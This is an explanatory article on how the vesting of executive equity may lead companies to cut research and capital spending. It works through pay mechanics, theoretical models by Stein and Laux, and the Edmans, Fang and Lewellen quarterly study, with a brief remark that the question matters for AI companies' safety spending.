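# Equity vesting, cuts to long-term investment, and safety spending at AI companies

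## How equity vests and why the date might matter

Equity vests when the shares, or rights to shares, that a company has promised an employee become the employee's to keep. Companies pay executives partly in equity so that executives gain when shareholders gain, and they delay vesting so that executives stay and keep an interest in the share price for some years. The executive and the board usually know the vesting date from the day of the grant.

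Economists have long suspected that vesting dates encourage myopia, which means giving up long-run value to raise short-run results or the current share price. An executive who expects to sell shares in March wants a high price then, and postponing an expense that lowers current profit is one way to get it. Most research on whether vesting dates known in advance change company spending concerns chief executives of listed US companies and their spending on research and equipment. The question also matters for AI companies, because they pay in equity too and their spending on testing, security and safeguards is an immediate cost with benefits that may come much later.

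### Stock, options and restricted stock units

Restricted stock consists of actual shares that the holder must give back if they leave too early. A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise to deliver a share once the holder meets certain conditions, usually continued service. A holder who doesn't meet them typically forfeits the units, according to Fidelity's *Help Glossary*. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, normally the market price on the day of the grant. If the share then rises from $100 to $120, the holder can buy it at $100 and gain $20. If it falls to $80, exercising the option would lose money, while an RSU still delivers a share worth $80. Strictly speaking, options become exercisable rather than "vest", but most writers use "vest" for both.

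Options once dominated executive pay, but over two decades companies have moved towards shares. The main reason, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Could Stock Options Make a Comeback?*, was a change in accounting rules that made companies charge option grants against earnings. FW Cook's *2025 Top 250 Report* (2025) found that by 2025 only 44% of the 250 largest US companies still gave executives options or similar awards.

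A grant can vest in one block, say on the third anniversary, or in instalments. *The Optimal Duration of Executive Compensation* (Gopalan, Milbourn and colleagues, 2012) found that most grants to top executives at US companies in 2006–09 took three to five years to vest, and many vested in instalments. Three years has since become the usual period at the largest companies. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season* (Benedict and Sayo, 2026) found that fewer than 10% of S&P 500 companies have time-based awards that proxy advisers class as long-horizon, meaning that vesting and any compulsory holding period together last at least five years.

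Start-ups and technology companies usually vest equity over four years with a one-year cliff, which means that nothing vests during the first year. A quarter of the grant vests at the end of that year, and the rest vests in monthly or quarterly instalments. Finance papers often use "cliff vesting" differently, to describe any grant that vests all at once. Many of these companies also give existing employees further awards, called refresh grants, each with its own vesting schedule.

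### A $4 million grant from award to sale

Suppose a listed company hires an executive and grants them 40,000 RSUs, worth $4 million at a share price of $100. The units vest over four years with a one-year cliff, so the executive gets nothing if they resign after eleven months. If they stay, they receive 10,000 shares on the first anniversary and 2,500 more each quarter for the next three years.

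Suppose the share price has reached $120 by that anniversary. The 10,000 shares are worth $1.2 million, which is taxed as income in full. At an assumed rate of 40%, the executive owes $480,000 and covers it by selling 4,000 shares or letting the company keep them. That leaves 6,000 shares, worth $720,000.

The executive may not be able to sell those 6,000 the same day, because many companies impose blackout periods, when insiders may not trade. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) cites earlier research in which 78% of companies had such a policy. The most common one allowed trading only from the third to the twelfth day after an earnings announcement. An executive under that rule sells just after investors have learned the latest profit figure, at a price that already reflects it.

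On the first anniversary the board awards a refresh grant of another $2.4 million, or 20,000 units at $120, vesting in sixteen equal quarterly instalments with no cliff. From then on 3,750 shares vest each quarter, 2,500 from the original grant and 1,250 from the new one. After a few more such grants, the number of the executive's shares vesting each quarter is fairly steady.

The vesting schedule determines how much a brief rise in the share price is worth to an executive. If the price rises 5% from $120 just long enough for the executive to sell, the rise adds $15,000 before tax to an ordinary instalment of 2,500 shares and $60,000 to the 10,000 shares that vest at the end of the cliff. It would add $240,000 if all 40,000 units vested at once.

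### Tender offers and lock-ups

Employees of a private company can't necessarily sell their equity when it vests, because there is no public market for it. NerdWallet's *Restricted Stock Units (RSUs)* notes that some private companies also attach a second condition to their RSUs, such as a stock market listing, so employees don't receive shares for years of service alone.

A tender offer lets holders turn vested shares into cash before a listing by selling a limited amount at a set price. The buyer is either the company or an outside investor, and the company often sets a date by which shares must have vested to qualify, according to Carta's *A founder's guide to the tender offer*. Carlton Fields' *Structuring an Employee Tender Offer Program* reports that these sales, once occasional, are becoming a standing part of pay at private companies. In April 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission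 (SEC) cut the minimum time an offer must stay open from 20 business days to 10, but for private companies the change applies only when the company buys its own shares for cash, according to Cooley's *Who's Got That Kind of Time?* (2026).

If the company does list its shares, a lock-up agreement usually bars existing holders from selling for a set time afterward. The usual term is 180 days, according to *Initial Public Offerings, Lockup Agreements*, a page for investors on the SEC's website. The price may drop as the end of the lock-up approaches, according to the same page, because investors expect a wave of sales. Some technology companies have negotiated staggered or early releases, according to Cooley's *Shares Eligible For Future Sale*, a drafting guide for companies going public. The guide also includes advice to check that the company has enough cash for the withholding tax on RSUs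 that vest while their holders cannot sell.

Suppose instead that the $4 million grant comes from a private company and the units vest on service alone. After eighteen months, 15,000 shares have vested. The company holds a tender offer at $130 and lets each person sell up to a fifth of their vested shares, so the executive sells 3,000 for $390,000. The company lists at the end of the third year with a 180-day lock-up. When the lock-up expires, 35,000 of the 40,000 shares have vested and, ignoring tax, the executive can sell the 32,000 they still hold on a single day. Shares vested every quarter, but the executive had little chance to sell them, so a high price was worth something to them only at the tender offer and at the end of the lock-up.

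### Why executives sell when shares vest

Executives can't sell shares before they vest, and the most obvious reason to sell afterward is to diversify. An executive's salary, reputation and future grants already depend on one company. Keeping every vested share ties personal savings to the same company, which most financial advisers would recommend against.

Tax is another reason the date might matter. US restricted stock and RSUs count as income when they vest, so holders owe tax even if they have received no cash. Recipients of restricted stock can choose to pay the tax at grant instead, but Edmans, Fang and Lewellen describe that choice as uncommon. Option holders generally owe no tax until they exercise their options.

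Companies may also have ownership guidelines, which require executives to hold a minimum amount of company stock. NASPP's *Stock Ownership Guidelines for Executives* (2025) describes a 2025 survey in which 88% of companies had such rules, and 84% required the chief executive to hold shares worth at least five times salary. Under a five-times rule, a chief executive with a $1 million salary and exactly $5 million in vested shares can't sell any of them. When another $1.2 million vests, the executive can sell that amount.

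Edmans and colleagues rely partly on this argument, which assumes that only vested shares count towards the minimum. It looks weaker today because about 60% of respondents to the NASPP survey also count unvested restricted stock and RSUs that depend only on continued service. At those companies, the $1.2 million already counted before it vested, so vesting creates no new room to sell. Diversification and tax are still reasons to sell there.

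Vesting doesn't make a sale certain. Armstrong, Core and Guay (2015) found that US chief executives hold a large amount of equity that neither vesting conditions nor ownership guidelines oblige them to keep. This seems to be partly because boards implicitly expect it and pay a premium for it, but most chief executives hold more than the premium would justify, and those with more power and more appetite for risk hold even more. A founder who never intends to sell has little reason to care about the price on a vesting date. Vesting can still matter across many companies as long as executives sell more, on average, in periods when more of their equity vests.

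### Why research is easy to cut

An executive who wants higher earnings this quarter can try to sell more or spend less. Cutting advertising may reduce sales within weeks, but research is far more convenient to cut, largely because of how accountants treat it.

US companies must generally subtract research and development spending from earnings in the period when they spend the money, according to KPMG's *Research and development* (2025). The rule dates from 1974 and exists because the future benefits of research are considered too uncertain to record the spending as an asset. Exceptions include certain software costs and purchased equipment that has another use after the project ends, but a researcher's salary reduces profit immediately.

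A company with 100 million shares could save $10 million by postponing a research project or by cancelling a machine that would have lasted five years. Postponing the project raises this quarter's pre-tax earnings by the full $10 million, or ten cents a share. Cancelling the machine raises them by only about $500,000, because the accounts would have spread its cost over twenty quarters. Cancelling the machine also saves some interest and leaves more cash on the balance sheet, so capital spending is also a possible target for cuts, though a less rewarding one.

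Any damage from the postponed project shows up years later, as a product that arrives late or never. Outsiders can see that the research budget fell, but they usually can't see which project stopped or what it would have earned, so even a patient investor has trouble estimating the loss. Postponing a project is also legal, and the executive can defend it as ordinary thrift. Sometimes that defense will be true, which is one difficulty in studying the subject.

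However, investors might take a research cut as a sign that the company has run out of good ideas, and value its shares less. An executive who expected that reaction would gain nothing by cutting.

### Holdings, sales and scheduled vesting

To test whether vesting affects spending, a researcher needs to know how much an executive stands to gain from a temporary rise in the share price. Suppose an executive holds *N* shares at price *P* and expects to sell a fraction *f* of them this quarter. A 1% rise that will fade by next quarter is worth 0.01 × *f* × *N* × *P* to the executive. The researcher can work out *N* and *P* from company filings, but not *f*, because the executive's plans to sell are private.

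Many older studies used the value of everything the executive owns, *N* × *P*, and left out *f*. A founder with a million shares at $120 and no plans to sell has $120 million at stake, but gains nothing from a temporary 1% rise in the share price. A hired chief executive who owns 30,000 shares and is about to sell 10,000 has $3.6 million at stake and gains $12,000 from the same rise. Ranking the two by total holdings would wrongly give the founder the stronger short-term incentive. Equity that an executive must keep for years may even discourage myopia, because the executive will still own it when the loss comes.

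Actual share sales seem like a better measure, but they have problems of their own. An executive who privately learns that the main product is failing may sell shares and cancel the follow-up project in the same quarter. The sale and the cut then appear together in the data, although neither caused the other. Other sales are unexpected even to the seller, such as one to pay for a divorce. These sales cannot have influenced a budget drawn up beforehand, so counting them makes any real relationship between sales and cuts harder to detect.

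*Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia*, a summary by Edmans, Fang and Lewellen of an early draft of their study, describes an ideal experiment in which a chief executive is forced to sell some shares for reasons unrelated to the company, and knows about the sale early enough for it to affect decisions. No one can run that experiment, but scheduled vesting is a reasonable substitute because the board set most of the dates years earlier, the executive knows them in advance, and sales tend to follow. The study therefore measures vesting equity, the value of the stock and options scheduled to vest in a given quarter. Each option counts as the fraction of a share that would gain as much from a small rise in the share price.

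The substitute is imperfect. Some grants vest only when the company hits a profit or share-price target, so a research cut that raises profit could cause the vesting instead of resulting from it. In the 2006–09 grants that Gopalan and colleagues examined, 95% of option grants had a fixed size and vested purely with time, but only 59% of stock grants did. Boards also choose schedules to suit the business. The same researchers found that executives' pay takes longer to vest, on average, at companies that do more research. A simple comparison between companies would therefore confuse the effect of vesting with other differences between them. Comparing quarters when much of the chief executive's equity vests with quarters when little does, at the same company, avoids most of this problem.

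## Models of why a manager about to sell would cut investment

Postponing research raises this quarter's earnings, but it may not raise the share price, because investors know that executives can improve earnings this way. If investors allow for this, an executive who drops a good project makes the company less valuable and gains nothing. Many academic economists in the 1980s dismissed worries about myopia for this reason. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers act myopically when they own too little stock or misunderstand what determines its price, which implies that giving them more stock would help.

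In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, Stein (1989) showed that managers who care about today's share price will give up good investments even when investors are fully rational, and that the more they care about it, the more they give up.

### Stein's model of hidden borrowing

Stein models a company whose annual earnings have a lasting part, which drifts up and down over time, and a temporary part, which is luck. Neither investors nor the manager can see the two parts separately, so investors treat a good year as a partial sign of good years to come. Suppose they raise their forecast for every future year by 20 cents for each unexpected dollar of earnings today. At a discount rate of 10%, 20 cents a year forever is worth $2, so an unexpected $1 million of earnings adds $2 million to the company's market value. The right increase in the forecast is 20 cents when the variance of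 yearly changes in the lasting part is a twentieth of the variance of the temporary part, and close to a dollar when luck has little effect on earnings.

The manager can raise this year's earnings by dropping a project or selling an asset too early, but this lowers next year's earnings. Stein calls this borrowing. The manager first drops projects that return barely more than the 10% shareholders require, so the first dollar borrowed reduces next year's earnings by about $1.10, and shareholders lose almost nothing. Each further dollar costs more because the manager has to give up better projects. Investors see the company's earnings but not how much the manager has borrowed to produce them.

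Suppose the company would earn $100 million a year if the manager didn't borrow from future earnings. Every year the manager brings forward $10 million, which reduces the next year's earnings by $13 million, so reported earnings settle at $97 million. Investors understand the manager's position, so they add back $3 million and correctly infer that underlying earnings are $100 million. They price the shares expecting $3 million to be wasted every year.

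If the manager stops borrowing, the $13 million cost of last year's borrowing still reduces this year's earnings, with no new $10 million to offset part of it. The company reports $87 million. Investors can't see that the manager has stopped, so they add back the usual $3 million and conclude that underlying earnings have fallen to $90 million. At $2 of market value per dollar of earnings, they value the company at $20 million less. A manager who is about to sell shares wants to avoid that loss and so keeps borrowing.

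Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither confessed. Shareholders would gain if managers didn't borrow from future earnings and investors didn't expect them to. But once investors took earnings at face value, a manager could fool them by borrowing, so the arrangement wouldn't last.

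The amount of borrowing depends on how much the manager is selling. Let *f* be the fraction of their shares that the manager sells this year, *r* the discount rate, and *a* the weight investors give to the latest earnings, which is 0.2 in the example. The manager keeps borrowing until the next dollar would cost this much of next year's earnings:

(1 + *r*) / (1 − *f*) × (1 + *f* × *a* / *r*)

A manager who sells no shares stops when the cost reaches $1.10, as shareholders would want. One who sells an eighth of their shares continues until it reaches $1.57, and so turns down any hidden investment that returns less than 57%, although shareholders would gain from anything above 10%. The inputs are invented, and Stein doesn't estimate real ones, but the example shows that a fairly small sale can matter when investors infer a lot from one year's earnings.

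The high hurdle also changes how to read some evidence that economists had used against myopia. Share prices outside the oil industry tend to rise when companies announce more capital spending, and Jensen inferred that managers who want a high price have no reason to hold back. Stein points out that prices should rise more on such announcements if managers do hold back, because a project that has cleared a 57% hurdle is better news than one that has only cleared 10%.

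Share prices may also reflect investors' efforts to allow for managers' borrowing from future earnings. In the early draft of their vesting study, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found that share prices responded less favorably to the same earnings when more of the chief executive's equity was vesting. Stein's model would predict this if investors keep track of vesting dates, though they might also have had other reasons to doubt those companies' earnings.

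### Where the model applies least

Managers of start-ups should feel less of this pressure. If a company's value rests on a product that doesn't exist yet, investors can learn little about later earnings from this year's, so *a* is close to zero. A money manager told Stein that analysts of high-tech start-ups joked, "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." A mature company's current earnings are a better guide to its future, so its managers have more reason to protect them.

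The model also depends on investors not seeing when a manager raises current earnings at the expense of later ones. Stein's examples of investments that are hard to see are client service, which is recorded among other operating costs, and temporarily low prices meant to win market share. He expects managers not to cut spending on factories and equipment, because the accounts show it clearly. Research spending is partly visible, since outsiders can see the total but not which projects the company stopped.

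This makes the theory hard to test, because the kinds of investment that company accounts record best are the ones Stein's managers are least likely to cut. Finding no cuts in capital spending would therefore be little evidence about client service or pricing. If a study did find such cuts, there would need to be some reason why investors missed or misread something so visible.

A manager who has no shares vesting this quarter and wants to keep every share may still care about today's price, because a takeover could force a sale or because the company has to issue new stock to pay for its plans.

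### What a sale is worth and what it costs

Stein's manager sells the same fraction of their shares every year, but real vesting schedules are less regular. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen therefore use a more general expression for the chief executive's wealth. With a salary *S* and *N* shares, to be sold over several quarters, it is:

*W* = *S* + *N* × (*f*₀*P*₀ + *f*₁E[*P*₁] + *f*₂E[*P*₂] + …)

Here *P*₀ is today's share price, E[*P*₁] is the price the executive expects next quarter, and so on. The executive sells a fraction *f*₀ of the holding this quarter, *f*₁ next quarter, and *f*₂ and the rest in the quarters after that, and these fractions add up to one. Wealth is salary plus the proceeds from shares sold now at today's price and shares sold later at the price on the day of sale.

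Suppose a cut raises today's price by *g* percent and lowers every later price by *l* percent. If the price would otherwise have stayed level, the executive gains on the fraction *f*₀ and loses on the rest, and breaks even when:

*f*₀ × *g* = (1 − *f*₀) × *l*

An executive who is selling $1 million of stock and keeping $7 million gains $10,000 from a temporary 1% rise in the share price and loses $70,000 from a lasting 1% fall. Cutting investment to raise the price temporarily therefore benefits the executive only if the lasting loss, in percentage terms, is less than one seventh of the temporary gain. For a 1% rise, the executive would accept a lasting fall of up to about 0.14%. At a company worth $1 billion, the executive would destroy no more than about $1.4 million of value to raise the market value briefly by $10 million.

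Stein's 57% comes from the same calculation. In the earlier example, an extra dollar of earnings is worth $3 to whoever owns the shares at that moment. They receive $1 as a dividend, because Stein's company pays out everything it earns, and gain $2 from a higher share price. An executive who sells one share for every seven kept will accept a lasting loss of up to a seventh of $3, or 43 cents. Giving up $1.57 next year instead of $1.10 is a loss of about 43 cents in today's money.

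Edmans, Fang and Lewellen argue that unvested equity limits how much value a rational chief executive would destroy. In their sample, the average ratio of vesting to unvested equity is close to one to seven. Old shares that the executive intends to keep lower the limit further. Even a small sale still gives the executive some reason to cut investment, because the first projects to go are barely worth doing and dropping them costs shareholders almost nothing. Under these models, modest cuts at many companies are more likely than ruinous cuts at a few.

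The $7 million deters the executive from cutting investment only if they still hold it when the damage comes out. Suppose the damage will stay hidden for two years, and the executive can sell $3 million of the $7 million before then at the inflated price. They would then sell $4 million in total before the damage comes out and still hold $4 million afterward, so the cut is profitable for them whenever the lasting loss in the share price is smaller than the temporary gain. Unvested equity can therefore encourage a cut if it vests soon enough.

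### Delayed vesting as a remedy

If the danger is that executives can sell their shares before the damage appears, boards could make them wait longer. *Dynamic CEO Compensation* (Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues, 2012) sets out a pay system designed partly around this idea. Its example of what to avoid is Angelo Mozilo, who ran the mortgage lender Countrywide Financial and made $129 million from stock sales in the year before the subprime crisis began.

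Under their proposal, the company puts the executive's pay into a locked account and releases a fixed fraction of it each month, continuing for several years after the executive leaves. The company also keeps a constant percentage of the account in its own stock, so that a falling price doesn't weaken the executive's incentive to work. If an account holds $6 million in stock and $4 million in cash and the share price halves, the company uses $1.2 million of the executive's cash to buy more stock, which brings the stock back to 60% of the account.

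In a 2011 draft of *Dynamic CEO Compensation*, an executive's pay should stay tied to the share price after retirement for as long as the damage from any cut could stay hidden. If damage could stay hidden for five years, the executive would receive the last of the money five years after leaving. One of the draft's examples is spending on factory safety, which benefits the company only if there is a disaster. An executive who cuts it and sells their shares within a year will probably never bear the cost.

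Making executives wait for their pay isn't always enough to deter cuts, because they may care less about later pay. Suppose a cut adds 0.9 percentage points to this year's return for every point it takes off next year's, and the two years' returns affect pay equally. An executive who values next year's pay at 85% of this year's would gain from the cut, but one who values it at 95% would not. To deter the first executive, the board has to make pay more sensitive to the share price as time goes on.

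All this puts more risk on executives, who will want more pay in return. Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues consider that extra pay small compared with the benefit. If better incentives add 1% to the value of a $10 billion company, shareholders gain $100 million, far more than any premium for risk. But the 1% is an assumption, and it covers the benefit of the whole scheme, including harder work, rather than longer vesting alone.

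### When long vesting encourages myopia

In that model, the executive serves a fixed term and never resigns or gets fired. *Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment* (Laux, 2011) shows that the risk of dismissal can reverse the conclusion. In Laux's model, the board hires a new chief executive without knowing whether the executive suits the company. The executive divides a budget between a short-term project and a more valuable long-term one. If the early results are bad, the board replaces the executive, who forfeits any unvested options.

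When all the options vest at the end, the executive gets paid only if the company succeeds early enough to save the executive's job and then succeeds again later. Suppose the chance of success in each period is 30%, plus up to 40 percentage points in proportion to the share of the budget that period's project receives. Putting the whole budget into the long-term project gives a 30% chance of early success and a 70% chance of later success, so a suitable executive collects 21% of the time. Splitting the budget evenly gives a 50% chance in each period, so the executive collects 25% of the time.

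The executive prefers the even split no matter how valuable the long-term project is. If a late success were worth twice as much as an early one, and replacing the executive cost little, shareholders would want the whole budget in the long-term project. Long vesting ties the executive's pay to the early result, because that result determines whether they will still have the job when the options vest.

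Laux proposes letting some options vest early but not letting the executive exercise them until later. A dismissed executive then keeps options that pay only if the company does well under a successor, so they have less to fear from a bad first year and more reason to care about the long run. Cash severance would also reduce the fear, but it wouldn't give the executive a stake in the company's later performance. Early vesting also rewards executives who didn't try, so the best contract for shareholders still allows some myopia. Laux warns that rules imposing minimum vesting periods could make myopia worse.

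The warning applies mainly to new chief executives whose ability is still in doubt. Laux accepts the usual case for long vesting when the board is unlikely to remove the chief executive. His paper is purely theoretical, so it does not establish how often the fear of losing unvested equity outweighs the wish to protect its value. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen therefore treat the effect of unvested equity on investment as uncertain in theory.

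Under both Laux's contract and the locked account, former executives still own equity that they can't sell yet. The main danger is a rule that takes the equity away when they leave. The 2011 draft of *Dynamic CEO Compensation* would have executives forfeit part of the account if they left early, and the problem Laux describes could return if the board applied that rule to people it had fired.

### Reasons to spend too much

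In Stein's model, managers underinvest because investors can't see what they are doing. Bebchuk and Stole (1993), in *Do Short-Term Objectives Lead to Under- or Overinvestment in Long-Term Projects?*, found that a concern for today's share price can also make managers overinvest. In their model, managers invest too little in long-term projects if investors can't observe the amount, but too much if investors can see the amount and not how productive it is. Heavy spending then suggests that the company has good projects, so managers who want a high share price have a reason to spend more.

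This seriously complicates predictions about research budgets, because listed companies publish the total. An executive about to sell might even increase research spending to look confident. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen doubt that this effect dominates, and cite earlier evidence that investors undervalue research, in which case a cut could raise the share price. They add that any such effect would make it harder to find a link between vesting and lower research spending. If researchers still find cuts, the effect was too weak to prevent them.

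Managers may also overspend for reasons of their own, in which case a cut needn't be myopic. In the main model of *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023), managers enjoy running large research programs, and boards restrain them by penalizing missed profit targets. Terry fitted the model to data on US companies and estimated that this pressure raises the average company's value by about 1%. It also lowers economic growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, because other companies and customers would have shared the benefits of the lost research. A cut can therefore help shareholders while hurting everyone else. Terry studied profit targets, not vesting, but the same uncertainty applies to any cut that coincides with a vesting date, because a smaller budget doesn't show whether the lost project was worth its cost.

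### The conditions for myopia

In these models, vesting leads executives to cut long-term investment only if they plan to sell their shares before the damage appears. If a lock-up or the lack of a market delays the sale, some of the damage from earlier cuts may be visible before they can sell.

The price at which the executive sells must also respond to short-run results. A private company has no daily share price, although recent results may still influence the price in a tender offer. Buyers who value a company for a product that is years away may care little about this year's profit, or may even offer less after a cut that seems to delay the product.

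Outsiders must also be unable to see what the company will lose from the cut, and some evidence suggests that their information affects investment. Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2023), in *The Horizon of Investors' Information and Corporate Investment*, found that companies whose projects took longer to pay off invested more when investors' long-term information improved. Companies with short-term projects did the same when short-term information improved. An executive has less to gain from dropping a ten-year project when investors can judge what it would have been worth.

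## Quarterly records of vesting and investment at US companies

In theory, vesting could reduce investment, increase it or make no difference, so answering the question requires company records. The main test is by Edmans and colleagues, who compared quarterly investment at 2,043 listed US companies with the value of the chief executive's equity vesting in the same quarter. They found that investment grew less in quarters when more equity vested. The final version, published in 2017, covers fiscal years 2007 to 2010, and its estimates differ from those in the 2013 and 2014 drafts.

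### Working out when equity vested

Since 2006 the SEC has required companies to list every stock and option award that a top executive holds. Equilar, which sells pay data, collects these lists for about 3,000 US companies. The records are annual, so the researchers had to work out which quarter each award vested in.

One example is James McCann, the chief executive of 1-800-Flowers.com. In June 2008 he had 20,000 unvested options to buy shares at $8.45. A year later he had 10,000, and he had received no new options on those terms, so 10,000 must have vested. These options were due to expire on December 2, 2014. Options usually vest and expire on anniversaries of the grant, which places the vesting in the last quarter of 2008. Another 10,000 options vested in the same quarter. Together the 20,000 options gave him the same exposure to the share price as about 16,300 shares, worth $98,000.

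Stock has no expiry date, so it is harder to infer when it vests. The company reported that 67,434 of McCann's shares vested during the year, but neither of the stock grants in Equilar's records was due to vest then. The researchers assumed that the shares came from older grants, also made in October and May like those two, and assigned half the shares to each of the quarters containing those months. The first half was worth $203,000 and the second $70,000, because the share price had fallen from $6.02 to $2.07. McCann's vesting equity therefore comes to $301,000 in one quarter, $70,000 in another and nothing in the other two.

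The even split is a guess, but 83% of the companies that granted restricted stock more than once after 2006 made grants in the same month again. The method also assumes that stock vesting in instalments vests once a year, which is riskier. At a technology company whose stock vests every month or quarter, the method would put a whole year's shares into one quarter. Random errors of this kind usually make a real relationship harder to detect, so they are unlikely to have produced the result.

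McCann also owned about 36 million shares that had already vested, worth $232 million, so another $301,000 can't have changed his incentives much. The study includes many chief executives with far smaller holdings, but its averages also include people like McCann.

### Comparing each company with itself

The researchers excluded utilities, banks and other financial companies, leaving 26,724 observations, each covering one chief executive at one company in one quarter. On average, $785,000 of equity vested in a quarter, while the executive held another $5.66 million that was still unvested. The test depends on the amounts that vested being very uneven. Nothing vested in 62% of quarters, but about $4.5 million or more vested in one quarter out of twenty.

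The researchers estimated this equation:

change in investment = *a* + *b* × vesting equity + controls + company, year and quarter effects + error

The change in investment is this quarter's spending minus last quarter's, divided by the company's total assets. If executives cut investment when their equity vests, *b* should be negative.

The company effects give each company its own average, so the estimate doesn't come from comparing a drug maker with a retailer. The year effects account for events that hit all companies, such as the 2008 financial crisis, and the quarter effects account for shared seasonal patterns.

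Vesting and investment might move together for other reasons. A rising share price, for example, makes vesting equity more valuable and often means that the company has good projects to invest in. The researchers therefore controlled for recent share returns and the company's market value relative to its assets. They also controlled for the company's size, age, cash, debt and profitability, and for the executive's age, time in the job, salary, bonus and other equity. Leaving out all the controls hardly changed the results.

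Because the study compares each company with itself, it can detect only a response to changes in the amount vesting. The manager in Stein's model sells the same fraction of their shares every year and always invests too little. The company effects would absorb that steady shortfall, so *b* would be zero however large the shortfall was.

The same limit applies to one of the study's recommendations, that boards spread vesting evenly over the year instead of concentrating it on grant anniversaries. This would remove the quarters with the strongest temptation to cut investment, but it might create a smaller temptation in all four quarters. The estimates can't show which pattern does less harm.

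### How much investment fell

The researchers measured investment in five ways. Capital expenditure is what the company spends on buildings and equipment. Net capital investment is the change in the book value of those assets, so it also reflects depreciation and disposals. The table shows how much less each measure grew when vesting equity was one standard deviation higher. The standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, is $2.3 million here. The table's dollar figures are for a company with assets of $856 million, the median in the sample.

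| Measure of investment | Shortfall in the quarter, % of assets | Shortfall in the quarter, dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 0.014% | $119,000 |
| Capital expenditure | 0.021% | $177,000 |
| Net capital investment | 0.035% | $296,000 |
| Research plus capital expenditure | 0.037% | $316,000 |
| Research plus net capital investment | 0.052% | $445,000 |

Four of the five results are statistically significant at the 1% level, meaning that chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero less than 1% of the time. The fifth, for net capital investment, is significant at the 5% level.

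The study's headline figure is the quarterly shortfall in the last row multiplied by four, which is about 0.2% of assets a year, or $1.8 million at the median company. Edmans and colleagues describe this as 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets, which implies an average ratio of about 1.9%. That looks low for a full year, because figures in their 2014 draft imply that research alone averaged more than 5% of assets a year. If 1.9% is a quarterly average, the quarterly shortfall is closer to 3% of normal investment than to 11%. The dollar figures don't depend on this comparison.

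On either reading, the cuts are modest, as expected if unvested equity limits how much damage an executive is willing to do. Vesting also accounts for little of the variation in quarterly investment changes, since the whole equation, including all the controls, explains only 5% to 10% of it.

The median company earned roughly $10 million a quarter, so spending $119,000 less on research would still raise its profit by about 1% before tax. The same study found that companies also issued more positive earnings guidance in these quarters.

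The fall in capital expenditure is harder to explain. Spending $177,000 less on equipment that lasts five years reduces depreciation by only about $9,000 in the first quarter. Stein expected managers not to cut such visible spending. Edmans and colleagues point out that buying equipment also weakens measures of financial strength that investors may watch. Even so, an executive who cared only about this quarter's earnings would cut research much more than equipment, whereas the estimates show a larger cut to equipment.

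The results are also weaker for the level of investment than for its growth. All five estimates for the level were negative, but only one was significant at 5% and another at 10%. The researchers suggest that slowing growth is easier than shrinking a budget, because a company can postpone hiring without laying anyone off. But investment can also fall from one quarter to the next because it was unusually high in the first, and the weak results for levels don't rule that out.

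### From vesting to selling

Executives sold more shares in quarters when more of their equity vested, as expected if vesting matters because executives want to sell, but the increase was small. One standard deviation more vesting equity was associated with $140,000 more in share sales that quarter, which is 16% of average sales and about six cents for each extra dollar that vested.

A chief executive who sells an extra $140,000 of stock gains only $1,400 from a 1% rise in the share price, which seems a weak reason to change a company's budget. The $140,000 average may be misleading, because chief executives sold nothing in 68% of quarters and a small number of large sellers could account for most of the cuts. Edmans and colleagues don't report whether the cuts were larger at companies whose executives went on to sell.

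The researchers tested the link between executives' stock sales and investment in two steps. They used vesting equity to predict how much each executive would sell, then found that investment grew less on all five measures when predicted sales were higher. Actual sales had almost no relationship with investment growth, which the researchers attribute mainly to unplanned sales.

The two-step method assumes that vesting affects investment only by making executives want to sell. Earlier research cited in the study suggests that vesting also makes chief executives more likely to leave, and a company between leaders may postpone large projects. The researchers controlled for new chief executives, which partly addresses this problem.

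### Did boards choose weak quarters?

Investment might fall in quarters when equity vests even if executives don't respond to vesting. Boards could schedule equity to vest in quarters when they expect the company to have few good projects. A board might do this deliberately if it feared that vesting would tempt the executive to cut good projects in a strong quarter, but it would have to predict the weak quarter several years ahead.

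To test this explanation, Edmans and colleagues counted only grants at least two years old and dropped grants from before 2006, whose dates they couldn't see. All five estimates remained negative, four of them significant at the 5% level or better and the fifth at the 10% level. Recent news about the company's prospects therefore can't explain the result, because the boards had set these schedules before the news arrived.

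Using old grants does less to rule out the effects of predictable seasons. Companies tend to make grants in the same month each year, so equity tends to vest in the same quarter each year. If a company always slows its building work in winter and its grants always vest in winter, investment would fall in every vesting quarter even if the executive ignored vesting. The quarter effects remove only the seasonal patterns that companies have in common.

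Seasons could explain the whole result only if vesting coincided with each company's own slow quarter more often than chance would produce. That could happen if companies in the same industry share both a budget cycle and a grant calendar. Comparing each quarter with the same quarter of other years at the same company would show whether seasons explain the result, but the study reports no such test.

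When equity vests only if the company meets a profit target, investment cuts could also cause the vesting by raising profits. The researchers therefore repeated the test with grants that vest purely with time, and all five estimates were negative and significant at the 1% level. This is probably their strongest check, because investment cuts cannot affect when these grants vest.

They also estimated the effects of options and stock separately. Options had a significant effect on four of the five measures, while stock had a significant effect on only two, neither of which combines research with capital spending. Stock may matter less, or the uncertain vesting dates may have hidden its effect. Options made up more than three quarters of the vesting equity in the sample, so the evidence is weaker for the stock awards that have since replaced them at many companies.

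### Were the lost projects worth having?

Even if vesting causes the cuts, the cuts may be good for the company. Chief executives who normally spend too much, like the managers in Terry's model, may stop overspending when they expect to sell shares. The researchers can't observe what the lost projects were worth, so their tests of this explanation are indirect.

The first test was for signs of a wider efficiency drive. An executive trying to run the company better would probably also buy materials more cheaply, reduce other expenses and sell more. Yet vesting equity had no detectable relationship with the cost of goods relative to sales, operating expenses relative to sales, or sales growth. This is evidence against a wider drive, but the executive may already have been running everything else well and have let only the investment budget grow too large.

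They then checked whether investment recovered, because a company should eventually start a good project it has postponed but has no reason to bring back a wasteful one it has dropped. The recovery was slow and uneven. Research growth was lower again in the quarter after vesting, flat in the next and higher in the third. Research and net capital investment together barely changed in the first quarter after vesting and recovered strongly in the second.

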